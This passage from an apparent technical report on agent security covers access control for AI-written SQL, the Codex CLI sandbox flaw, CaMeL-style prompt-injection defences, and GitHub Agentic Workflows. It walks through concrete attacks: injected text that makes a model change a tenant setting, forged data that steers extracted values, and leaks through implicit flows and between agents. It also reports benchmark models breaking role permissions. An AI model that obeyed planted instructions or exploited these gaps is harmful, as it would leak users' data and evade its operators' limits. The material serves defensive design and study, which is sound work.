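A more recent survey by the security company RedAccess found more than 5,000 AI-built web applications with virtually no security or login, and about 40% of them exposed sensitive data. Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* quotes Wired's report on the work. (Vibe coding means having AI write a program from a description.) The count shows that there are many such applications, but not what share of all AI-built applications they make up, because the researchers were looking for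 exposed ones.

The security company Xint looked more closely at a few applications, some newly built by AI and one a large existing application that AI had converted and hardened. Its scanner found 434 exploitable flaws in them, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*. The most common were missing limits on resource use, with 93 flaws, and authorisation flaws that let users reach data beyond their permissions, with 88. Xint had expected many injection flaws, including SQL injection, but found very few.

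That difference makes sense, because a parameterised query looks the same in every program and a model can learn it from examples. Whether a warehouse manager may see a customer's telephone number depends on the company, so a model can't learn it from example code. Flaws that let a user open someone else's record made up 11% of the flaws in the small new applications and 28% in the large one. Xint infers that fine-grained permissions break down as an application grows. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only one large application, which also differed from the others in age and origin.

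### A query written for each question

Suppose a company runs online shops for 300 small businesses and keeps all their orders in one table. This is a multi-tenant database, in which each shop is a tenant and a column called `shop_id` records whose order each row is. The company adds an assistant that answers shopkeepers' questions by writing SQL. The owner of shop 7 asks how much she has lost to refunds and returns, and the model writes:

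```
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE shop_id = 7 AND status = 'refunded' OR status = 'returned'
```

SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so this reasonable-looking query adds up refunded orders from shop 7 and returned orders from all 300 shops. Nobody attacked the system, but if the owner had asked for a list instead of a total, she would have seen her competitors' orders.

The company could inspect the query's text before running it. A simple program that looks for `shop_id = 7` would approve this query. A better one would parse the SQL and work out which tables, columns and rows the query can reach. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026), a design for controlling what company agents remember, puts its inspection in the database driver, which every query passes through, so an agent cannot skip it. If the program cannot parse a query, the design treats the result as maximally sensitive.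 An inspector that let through queries it couldn't parse would miss unusual ones, which are the most likely to cause trouble.

An inspector must interpret SQL exactly as the database does, including stored functions and views (saved queries that behave like tables). The design's proof that nothing leaks assumes the inspector finds every source a query uses, and the authors say their measured leak rates of zero follow from that assumption.

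The database already knows exactly which rows it is about to return, so the more reliable place for the check is inside it. The company can create a database role for each shop, with permission to read orders but not to change them, and attach a rule to the table:

```
CREATE POLICY own_shop ON orders FOR SELECT
USING ('shop_' || shop_id = current_user);
```

The `||` joins text, so a row from shop 7 produces `shop_7`. After the owner signs in, the server connects to the database as the role `shop_7` and runs the model's query. The faulty `OR` can no longer bring in other shops' orders, because the database filters their rows out of the results of any query. Even if the model left out `shop_id` altogether, the owner would still get only her own data. The reviewer now has to read the rule and the code that chooses the role, which are both short and stay the same from one question to the next.

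Many companies prefer to share one database role among all tenants and put the tenant's number in a session variable, a setting attached to the database connection. pgEdge, a PostgreSQL supplier, recommends this pattern in its documentation, and says the server should map each signed-in user to the correct tenant. In Google's *The Private Vault*, a worked example of a personnel assistant, the application sets the user's identity at the start of every transaction, and the database uses it to filter the rows.

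This works well when the application's own programmers write the queries. It is less safe when a model writes them, because PostgreSQL normally allows any role to change a custom setting of this kind, and a query can do so by calling a built-in function. A model misled by an injection might therefore switch the connection to shop 8 and then read shop 8's orders, and the row-level rule would allow it. The company has to prevent generated queries from changing the setting, or use separate roles.

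Even with row-level rules, the owner's total may be wrong, and a badly written query may slow the database for everyone. The company also needs column permissions to protect columns that a user should not see, such as a supplier's bank details.

### How often models respect access rules

A company could try to avoid this work by describing the access rules in the prompt. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*. They added invented job roles to three public collections of database questions, and listed the columns each role could use and the operations it could perform. Every model received the question, the role and its permissions, and had to write a permitted query or refuse.

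These are the shares of all questions on which a model broke the rules:

| Model | Spider (simplest) | BIRD | LiveSQLBench (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.0% | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| Snowflake-R1 7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

About 65% of the BIRD cases called for a refusal, so a model that completely ignored the permissions would break the rules about 65% of the time. Snowflake-R1, a model trained specifically to write SQL, broke them at about that rate. In one answer, it reasoned that a request required changing records, then wrote a query that only read them instead of refusing.

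The percentages overstate how dangerous the violations were. Fei and colleagues also count a query as a violation if it uses only permitted columns but the model should have refused the question. Of about 194 violations by GPT-5 mini on BIRD, 126 were of this type, which would have given the user a useless answer but no forbidden data. The model did name a forbidden column in 69 cases, or 4.5% of the questions, which is still far too many for a payroll database.

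The researchers then hid the forbidden columns from the model. GPT-5 mini broke the rules in 26.8% of cases, up from 12.7%. It usually answered a different question using the columns it could see. But it also named real forbidden columns more often, 144 times instead of 69, because it guessed likely names, such as `email` for a column of email addresses. Several weaker models did improve with the columns hidden.

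Training Llama-3-SQLCoder on examples with access rules reduced its violations on Spider from 50% to 6%, but the model also began to refuse 20% of all questions even though the role permitted them. Adding worked examples to the prompt gave no consistent benefit.

Fei and colleagues left row-level rules, the kind the 300 shops need, out of their main tests. Newer models would probably break fewer rules than those tested. But if each of the 300 shopkeepers asked ten questions a day, even a 2% violation rate would mean 60 violations a day.

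In *GROUND* (2026), a model working alone made security errors at a rate of 0.78 on a test of 100 business questions. Giving it definitions of the company's business terms reduced the rate to 0.35, and adding an explicit, enforced policy on rows reduced it to zero. The test is small, its questions are synthetic, and the team that built the winning system also designed the test. One would expect enforcement to eliminate these errors, so the more useful result is that good definitions alone still left the rate at 0.35.

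Fei and colleagues do not propose replacing the database's own checks, but they make the fair point that with only those checks, rejecting a query keeps the data safe and gives the user an error message instead of an answer. A model that understands the permissions can refuse politely or find a permitted way to answer.

In *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026) found a way to get permitted answers reliably. Their access rules depend on how a query uses a column. For example, an analyst might be allowed to see the average salary but not individual salaries. As the model writes the query, ordinary code keeps track of the current position in the SQL. Whenever the next word would be a column name, the code sets the probability of every column not permitted there to zero, so the model has to choose a permitted one.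 If no column is permitted, the system refuses.

With this method, three open models never broke the column rules on any of three tests. On the largest test, the models broke the rules in 1.7% to 41% of cases with plain prompting, depending on the model, and in 0.5% to 29% when asked to check their own queries. The best alternative was to regenerate any query that failed a check, which left violations in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases.

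The guarantee covers only the parts of SQL that the system supports, and the method needs access to the model's probabilities, which rules out most commercial models. A query can also follow a column rule and still reveal the data that the rule was meant to protect. For example, the system would allow a query for the average salary of all employees called Ana, which reveals her salary if there is only one Ana. A rule in the database would have to deal with the same problem, for instance by requiring a minimum group size.

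Some companies combine several of these measures. Mondal's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security* describes a system at PAR that signs each request cryptographically, has a model check the request's meaning, and uses ordinary code to isolate each tenant's data. PAR designed each layer to work independently, so the isolation should hold even if someone has manipulated the model. This is the company's own description of its product, not a test, but the design rightly leaves the final check to ordinary code.

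### A sandbox whose limits came from the model

The session variable was a limit that the model's own query could change. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI had a similar flaw in 2025 (CVE-2025-59532), even though ordinary code enforced its limits.

Codex has two layers of protection, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An approval policy determines when the agent must ask the user before acting. A sandbox restricts what the agent's commands can do, including where they can write files. A programmer who starts Codex in a project folder expects it to change files in that folder and leave the rest of the computer alone.

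Every command also runs in a working directory, the folder where it looks for files by default. The model chooses this directory for each command, and it needs to, because a project may keep its tests in one folder and its documentation in another. In the affected versions, the function that started the sandbox took a single directory and used it twice. Simplified, it did this:

```
def run(command, cwd):
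    sandbox.allow_writes_in(cwd)
    sandbox.execute(command, start_in=cwd)
```

If the model generated a request to run a command in the user's home folder, the sandbox let the command write anywhere there. The operating system enforced exactly the limit Codex set, but Codex had taken that limit from the model's request. The model might generate such a request for an innocent reason, such as looking for a missing file, or because it followed an instruction in a downloaded project.

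NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* lists versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 as affected and gives GitHub's severity score of 8.6. The separate block on network access still worked, so a command in the sandbox could not send files directly to an attacker. But it could have altered a start-up script, which the computer would later have run outside the sandbox.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0 by splitting the value in two, as Miggo's *CVE-2025-59532* explains:

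```
def run(command, command_cwd, sandbox_policy_cwd):
    sandbox.allow_writes_in(sandbox_policy_cwd)
    sandbox.execute(command, start_in=command_cwd)
```

The model still chooses `command_cwd`, but the other value comes from the folder where the user started the session. Michael Bolin, who wrote the fix, also added a test to verify that the two directories can differ, according to the fix's entry in *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/linux-sandbox* (2025), a public copy of the code.

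A reviewer could easily have approved the original function, because programs are routinely given a working directory and allowed to write in it. When a person types the commands, the sandbox can safely allow writes to the working directory, because the person already has the right to write there. The function became unsafe when a model started to supply the directory. A threat model would show this only if the analyst drew the sandbox's settings as data and traced where each one came from.

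A system must not compute a limit from the output that the limit is supposed to restrict. AWS's sample refund policy made this mistake by taking the order date from the model's own tool call. A reviewer can look for such mistakes by listing every value that an enforcement point uses and checking who can set it.

### What a reviewer gains from generated code

Although generated code can also lose a trust boundary, it has a large advantage over a prompt because people and tools can examine it before it runs. Static taint analysis could not trace a stranger's email through Copilot's model, but CoCo could trace a stranger's message through a generated extension of about 200 lines, and it was almost always right in the manual check. A tool can detect a missing sender check, and a developer can fix it permanently.

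Moving behaviour from a prompt into code can therefore make a boundary clearer. Suppose the refund shop asks a model to write the function that handles refunds, instead of asking it to handle each email. The model might misread "no more than 50 pounds" as a daily limit. It would make that mistake once, in a line the shop can read and correct, and the corrected function would treat every later email in the same way. No customer's email could change the line, because the model finished its work before the email arrived. (CaMeL applies a related idea to single requests, by having a model write a small program as a plan before it reads any untrusted text.)

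The shop would still need a model to judge unusual complaints. But many prompts contain fixed procedures that need no judgement, such as which department receives which form, and there is a strong case for turning those into code.

The advantage exists only if somebody examines the code. Moltbook's founder could have inspected its code, and outsiders found the hole within minutes of looking. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident that it was secure. A model can also write the tests, but if it omitted a permission from the code, it may well omit it from the tests.

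So the person who knows the rules should specify which requests must fail. Palmer advises owners of AI-built applications to sign in as one user and try to fetch another user's data. For the refund shop, a test would sign in as Tom, request an order that belongs to someone else, and pass only if nothing comes back.

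## CaMeL: fixing the plan before untrusted text is read

The refund function was safe from customers' emails because the model finished writing it before any arrived. An assistant can get similar protection for a single request if its model decides what to do before outside text enters the context. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this idea.

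### Two models with different rights

CaMeL grew out of Willison's (2023) *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which proposed dividing an assistant into two language models and a controller made of ordinary code. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads text from outside. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`, then to have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen. An email that says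 to delete the mailbox can spoil the summary, but it can't cause the deletion, because only the privileged model can delete mail and it never reads the email.

Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. He still called the design "pretty bad". One programming mistake could let outside text through to the privileged model, and a hostile summary could trick the user into pasting private data into a website.

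Debenedetti and colleagues also found that an attacker can change the data a plan uses without changing the plan itself. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and both the document's name and Bob's address are in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans this correctly, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can make it return their own address instead, and the assistant will then follow the user's plan and send them the document. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they prevent a value from changing the command but don't ensure that the value is the right one.

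### One request, step by step

CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged model write its whole plan as a short program. The program is in a restricted form of Python, a language that models already know well. For the request "Send Bob the file he asked for, to the address in his note", the program might be:

```
note    = find_note("Bob")
name    = ask_quarantined("Which file does Bob want?", note, str)
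address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", note, EmailAddress)
file    = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, subject="Your file", attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program and calls the tools and the quarantined model. Each question to the quarantined model ends with the type of answer allowed, so an attacker can't store a paragraph of instructions in `address`. He can still store his own address there.

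To deal with that, the interpreter attaches labels to every value. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds. One records the value's sources, which affect its integrity, or how far the system can trust it to guide actions. The other records who may read the value, which concerns secrecy. A value computed from several others keeps all their sources, and only people who may read all of those values may read the result.

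Suppose the project team, which includes the user, Bob and a contractor called Carol, can read and edit the note. The user has shared the file only with Bob. The labels would be:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `note` | The note, which the team can edit | The team |
| `name` | The note, through the quarantined model | The team |
| `address` | The note, through the quarantined model | The team |
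| `file` | The file store, and the note that supplied the name | The user and Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy. This is a Python function that receives the arguments with their labels and returns a decision and a reason. A simple one for email might be:

```
def may_send(to, attachment):
    if to.value in attachment.readers:
        return allow()
    return deny("This person may not read the attachment")
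```

If the note contains Bob's real address, the email goes out. If Carol has replaced it with her own or a stranger's, the policy blocks the call. Carol could still change the file's name in the note, and Bob would then receive the wrong file if he was allowed to read it.

If Bob asked for the file because he could not open it, this policy would refuse an honest request. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a policy that sends mail to trusted addresses and asks the user before sending to any other. The interpreter could make that question informative, because it has the exact address and a record that the address came from a note Carol could edit.

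The design also has a privacy benefit. The privileged model receives only the request, so a user could rent a powerful model for that role and run a small quarantined model on her own computer, where her notes and files would stay.

### What CaMeL guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can follow only a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of an `if` the program takes, but it can't add a branch or a tool call. The policies add a guarantee about the values in each call. Unlike a trained ranking of instructions, neither guarantee depends on how persuasive the attacker's text is.

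Both guarantees assume that the interpreter works correctly and that everything the privileged model reads is trustworthy. If the user pastes a stranger's text into her request, the privileged model will read it. The privileged model also reads tool descriptions, so CaMeL would not by itself have stopped the WhatsApp attack, in which a server changed its tool's description after the user had approved it.

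A fixed plan can also leave an attacker a lot of freedom. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) asked CaMeL to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. An attacker who controlled the file could choose the tools, even though the program never departed from its plan. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies switched off.

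The content of a permitted message can be wrong too. If a user asks to send today's schedule to her boss, a hostile calendar entry can alter the schedule that is sent. Stopping EchoLeak would have required a separate policy, because the data leaked through the answer Copilot displayed. A CaMeL version of Copilot would have to treat displaying an answer as a tool call and check what the answer could load. Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer before testing the system.

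### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, chat service, bank and travel site. Code checks whether the agent did what the user wanted. To test security, the benchmark pairs these tasks with attackers' goals and plants an injection in data the agent will read. The bank, for example, has 16 tasks and nine attackers' goals, which makes 144 pairs.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other researchers have since run it with different models and settings and found much larger drops in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, adapted CaMeL's published code and ran the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The rival defence, which lets the agent keep reading results and choosing its next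 step, completed 59.

Garby and colleagues traced much of the loss to the policies by running the banking tasks with them off and on. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks on GPT-5.2 and 71% on MiMo-v2.5, and five of 622 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, no attack succeeded, but completion fell by nearly half, to 37.5% on both models.

Many of the lost tasks are ones a cautious policy should refuse. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill whose account number is in a file that an outsider could have written. The interpreter gives an honest bill and a forged one the same labels, so a policy based on those labels can't allow one and block the other.

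The perfect security scores are also less impressive than they look, because in 97 of the 144 banking pairs the attack required a tool that a plan for the user's task would not normally contain. For example, an attacker who wants a payment cannot trigger one if the user only asked for a summary of last month's spending. The policies matter mainly in the other 47 pairs, where the plan already includes the tool that the attacker needs.

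### Forged data and lost labels

Choi and colleagues' test with forged data, from July 2026, included three versions of CaMeL:

| Version | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

Without policies, CaMeL had the same weakness as Willison's pattern. The forged records caused the quarantined model to return the attacker's value, and the program used it.

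The normal policies should have stopped many of these attacks but stopped only two more. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug in CaMeL, which dropped the label marking a value as untrusted when the quarantined model extracted that value from a tool's result. In the example with Bob, `address` would have lost the record that it came from the note, and a policy requiring a trusted address would have accepted it. The 23.1% therefore applies to the published software, and a repaired version might do much better.

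Garby and colleagues found a similar fault in CaMeL, which treated text as trusted even after a program had inserted an untrusted value into it. A label protects a value only if every operation passes it on, including routine ones such as joining two strings.

In strict mode, CaMeL completed only 36.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

### Implicit flows

Strict mode also tracks implicit flows, in which data influences an action through a decision, without the program copying any of it into the action. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a supplier £400 if Alice has approved the order:

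```
approved = ask_quarantined("Does Alice approve?", messages, bool)
if approved:
    pay(supplier, 400)
```

The user named the supplier and the amount, so both arguments are trusted, and the payment can pass a policy that checks only the arguments. But a forged message from Alice can determine whether the payment happens. In strict mode, everything inside the `if` also inherits the condition's labels, so the policy can block the payment because untrusted text influenced it.

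This also blocks useful work. A CaMeL version of the refund assistant might ask the quarantined model whether an email justifies a refund, then call `issue_refund` if so. The shop wants the customer's email to influence that decision. A strict policy against letting untrusted text influence payments would block every refund, so the shop would have to make an exception and rely on the £50 limit.

Even strict mode can miss an implicit flow. Garby and colleagues adapted a classic example from the 1970s, which in Python looks roughly like this:

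```
rich  = True
check = True
if balance > limit:
    check = False
if check:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider@example.com", "rich")
```

Suppose the balance is secret and above the limit. The program sets `check` to false, and the interpreter labels it secret. Because `check` is false, the program skips the line `rich = False`. The interpreter labels only what it runs, so `rich` keeps the public label it had at the start. The final condition therefore looks harmless, and the email tells an outsider that the balance is high.

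CaMeL can also leak information through repeated attempts. If a program fails, the privileged model writes another, and the code that manages these attempts runs outside the interpreter. A secret may affect whether a policy blocks a program, so each attempt can reveal a little more of that secret.

A privileged model that has processed no hostile text is unlikely to write programs like these. They would more likely result from an accident or from the user pasting an attacker's text into the request. These gaps still matter because the system's main attraction is its guarantee.

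Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori to close them. It runs in a small programming language whose interpreter has computer-checked security proofs. Randori tests its program on invented data, so that errors can't reveal anything real, and runs it on the user's data only once it works. While writing the program, the model can also approve particular uses of untrusted data, such as paying the account named in a bill.

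With its checks always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks on GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment based on a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the model's power to approve untrusted data, completion on the other two models fell from 75% to 62.5% and from 65% to 54%. Randori improves on CaMeL's trade-off, but the researchers tested it only on banking tasks, with some of CaMeL's policies. Its approvals also depend on a model's judgement, and a model that approved too freely would let attacks through.

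### Six patterns and FIDES

CaMeL is the most general of several designs that limit what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a group that includes Debenedetti, describe six:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A hostile request can pick the wrong action from the list |
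| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | A privileged model handles the quarantined model's answers only by name | Change those answers |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Change values and steer existing branches, unless a policy forbids it |
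| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

The simpler patterns suit narrow jobs. If an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department, map-reduce can use a separate model to read each file and answer yes or no. Instructions in a hostile file can cause it to be counted as an invoice, but they can't make the agent send a different file. Context minimisation helps when the user may be the attacker. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a large discount. The software turns the request into a database search and deletes the customer's words before the model presents the results.

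*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses labels like CaMeL's but does not require a complete plan at the start. The agent works in the usual loop, but when a tool returns data less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores the data and shows the model only a variable name. The model can therefore read an email's trusted fields while its body stays hidden. The model can also ask to see the body and will be shown it, but from then on the whole context counts as untrusted and the policies block consequential tools.

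Costa and colleagues also include an answer's type in its label. A yes or no from the quarantined model carries one bit of information, while free text can carry instructions, so a policy can allow the yes or no and block the text. The refund shop could use this for its exception by letting a customer's email influence whether `issue_refund` runs but not which order or account it uses.

On AgentDojo, no real attack succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. Using GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of the tasks in each of the four environments, while an ordinary agent without policies completed 70% to 99%. The gap was smaller with the stronger o1 model. FIDES doesn't track implicit flows, because doing so would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read a secret. This makes it more useful than strict mode for everyday work, but its guarantee is weaker.

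### Whether the boundary has to be outside the model

All these designs assume that a developer should not rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training alone can never guarantee this separation. If a system judges whether text is a command only from its content, an attacker can write text that the system misclassifies. They present a theorem that, for any such system, some text has a nonzero probability of fooling it.

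The theorem is weaker than it sounds. Its short proof largely restates the assumption that every judgement based on content is forgeable, and it establishes only a probability above zero, which could be one in a trillion. It also doesn't cover systems that attach an origin label to text through a separate channel. But it does show that a guarantee needs a mark of origin that the attacker's words can't alter and a check that the model can't override.

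Bhattarai and Vu propose three mechanisms, all of which have close equivalents in CaMeL. Ordinary code checks each action against a fixed list of action types and rules, labels control where information may go, and the part that reads outside material is separate from the part that acts. Bhattarai and Vu claim that a correct implementation prevents forbidden actions but not all harmful ones, since an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful email. CaMeL's lost labels showed that a correct implementation is hard to achieve.

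### Who writes the policies

Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence he had seen, but he was nervous about asking users to write security policies. He has worked in application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's permission system hard. Overly cautious policies would also bring back approval fatigue.

Developers can take over much of this work, because each policy applies to a tool, not to an individual request. The refund shop would need one policy for `get_order` and one for `issue_refund`, however many emails arrived. Writing policies for a general assistant connected to fifty services is much harder, since the right rule for sending a file depends on whose file it is and why the user wants to send it.

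CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, makes some policies easier to state and enforce. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must be closed or passed to the response team". CaMeLoT maps all the program's possible paths and checks such rules before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan, for example by adding a missing approval before a step that disconnects a computer from the network.

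CaMeLoT can also use a language model to translate rules from plain English into formal logic. Ordinary code rejects malformed rules, but a well-formed rule can still mean something the company did not intend.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some requests can't be turned into a complete program in advance. "Do the jobs on my to-do list" is one, because the agent has to read the list to know which tools it needs. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as having steps that depend on the data. The share is 5% in the office environment but over 40% in banking and chat.

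An ordinary agent can change course after an unexpected result, but a program can handle only the cases its author foresees, with an `if` for each. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from unforeseen cases. In several of their trials, one agent asked another for data on a particular machine or period and received data for a different one. The program had no step to check for this and used the wrong data. The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's results before any tool runs, so developers must add it to the tool descriptions.

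CaMeL reduces task completion less when the model is more capable. On a set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These tests had no policies, so they measure only the effect of planning ahead. A more capable model can write a better plan, but the policy will still block a payment that it forbids.

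### Several CaMeL agents together

Dividing work among several agents can undo the protection, even if each agent runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, another sent messages, and a third directed both. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

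The directing agent correctly labeled the summary as untrusted data, but it pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent without passing on that label. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

The repair is much like a parameterised query. Each request between agents now has a message, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and a separate set of variables, which that model can use only by name. The interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering the message, and variables keep their labels when they pass between agents. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the repair. However, the repair uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it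 also fails to account for lines that do not run.

### Adoption

Few products appeared to work this way by mid-2026. The browser and coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked all put trusted and untrusted data into one context. Companies that sell general assistants have a reason to hesitate, since customers notice every failed task but rarely notice an attack.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, and they recommend building agents for specific jobs. CaMeL's drawbacks are much smaller for such agents. A company that automates its invoices knows the steps in advance, needs to write policies for only a few tools, and can check each account number against its own list of suppliers.

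## GitHub Agentic Workflows: declared boundaries and the leak they did not cover

Software projects have many narrow jobs whose limits a company can set in advance, such as sorting new bug reports, finding out why a test failed and updating the documentation after the code changes. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents for these jobs. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub released a preview in February 2026 and opened the product to every repository on its site on 28 October.

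In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a project's maintainers declare in a short header what the agent may read and change, and ordinary code enforces those limits. The model chooses its own steps within them, unlike in CaMeL, where it must write a complete plan first. In July 2026, Noma Security described how one of these agents had published a file from a private repository. GitHub had already written that its filter did not prevent leaks of this kind.

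### A task and its header

GitHub Agentic Workflows is built on GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs in response to events in a repository, which holds a project's code and discussions. For example, maintainers use Actions to test every proposed change. Each job follows a configuration file called a workflow and executes on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine.

An agentic workflow begins as a text file. At the top, between two lines of dashes, is the header. The task follows in plain language. For an imaginary project called Kettle, the file might look like this:

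```
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
network:
  allowed: [defaults]
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: ["acme/kettle"]
    min-integrity: none
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
---
Read the new issue. If it repeats an older one, name the older
issue in a comment. Otherwise, ask for any missing details.
```

GitHub's *How They Work* explains that a compiler turns this file into an ordinary Actions workflow, and that maintainers should keep both files in the repository. The compiler rejects malformed headers and pins each outside component to an exact version. In strict mode, which is the default, it also refuses a header that asks for permission to write. Several components then act on the different parts of the file:

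| Part of the file | What acts on it |
|---|---|
| `on` | GitHub Actions starts a run when someone opens an issue |
| `permissions` | GitHub's servers limit the workflow's own access token to reading |
| `network` | A firewall blocks connections to sites outside the list |
| `tools` | A gateway limits which repositories and authors the agent can read |
| `safe-outputs` | A separate job posts at most one comment |
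| The sentences at the end | The model interprets them |

If a hostile issue makes the model ignore its task, the agent can still post only one comment. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires the software to take the issue number from the event that started the run, unless the maintainer has explicitly let the agent choose where to post. This avoids the mistake in Codex CLI, where the sandbox took its limits from the model's own request.

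The model still determines the text of the comment. The task is to discuss duplicates and missing details, but the header would also allow a comment on an unrelated subject.

### An agent that GitHub assumes is hostile

Developers can also run a coding agent directly in an ordinary workflow. Depending on its configuration, the runner may hold a repository token, cloud credentials, keys for publishing packages and keys for other companies' services (Microsoft, 2026). By default, everything in a workflow runs in one trust domain, which is convenient for a fixed script. But an agent that reads strangers' comments there can become a confused deputy with access to all those credentials.

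The "Comment and Control" findings showed that text an outsider put in a pull request or comment could make several coding agents in GitHub Actions disclose credentials from their runners.

GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, describes a design meant to prevent this. Its threat model assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it should not, communicate through unintended channels, and misuse the permitted ones. The safeguards therefore have to work even after an injection has succeeded.

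GitHub first isolates the agent in a container on the runner, without the keys it needs. A separate gateway holds the credentials for the agent's tools, and a proxy holds the key to the language model. To read an issue, the agent calls the gateway, which makes the authenticated request and returns the result. An attacker can inject an instruction to print the agent's environment variables, but those keys won't be among them.

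Complete isolation would make the agent much less useful, because it needs compilers and other programs installed on the runner. GitHub gives it a read-only view of the runner's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. The October specification also allows the agent a GitHub token that can read but never write. Such a token is still worth protecting if it can read private repositories.

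The firewall lets the agent reach only approved domains. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the proxy that handles requests to the language model does not distinguish the agent from other code running inside the container. Malicious code there could therefore use the model at the maintainer's expense without obtaining the key. A default cap limits spending to $10 per run.

GitHub calls its system for changes safe outputs. When Kettle's agent wants to comment, it calls a tool that adds a record to a file, roughly like this:

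```
{"type": "add_comment", "body": "This looks like issue 212."}
```

After the agent exits, a threat-detection job examines the file. If it finds no threat, a second job, which has write permission, checks that the header allows comments and that there is only one comment. This job also removes forbidden web addresses and text that looks like a credential, then posts the comment. The agent never has this job's write token, so a hijacked agent cannot skip the checks by calling GitHub itself.

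Most of these checks are deterministic, but the threat-detection job by default uses another language model, instructed to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. This model reads material that an attacker may have influenced, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such filters can do badly against attackers who adapt. Maintainers can add conventional scanners to the job.

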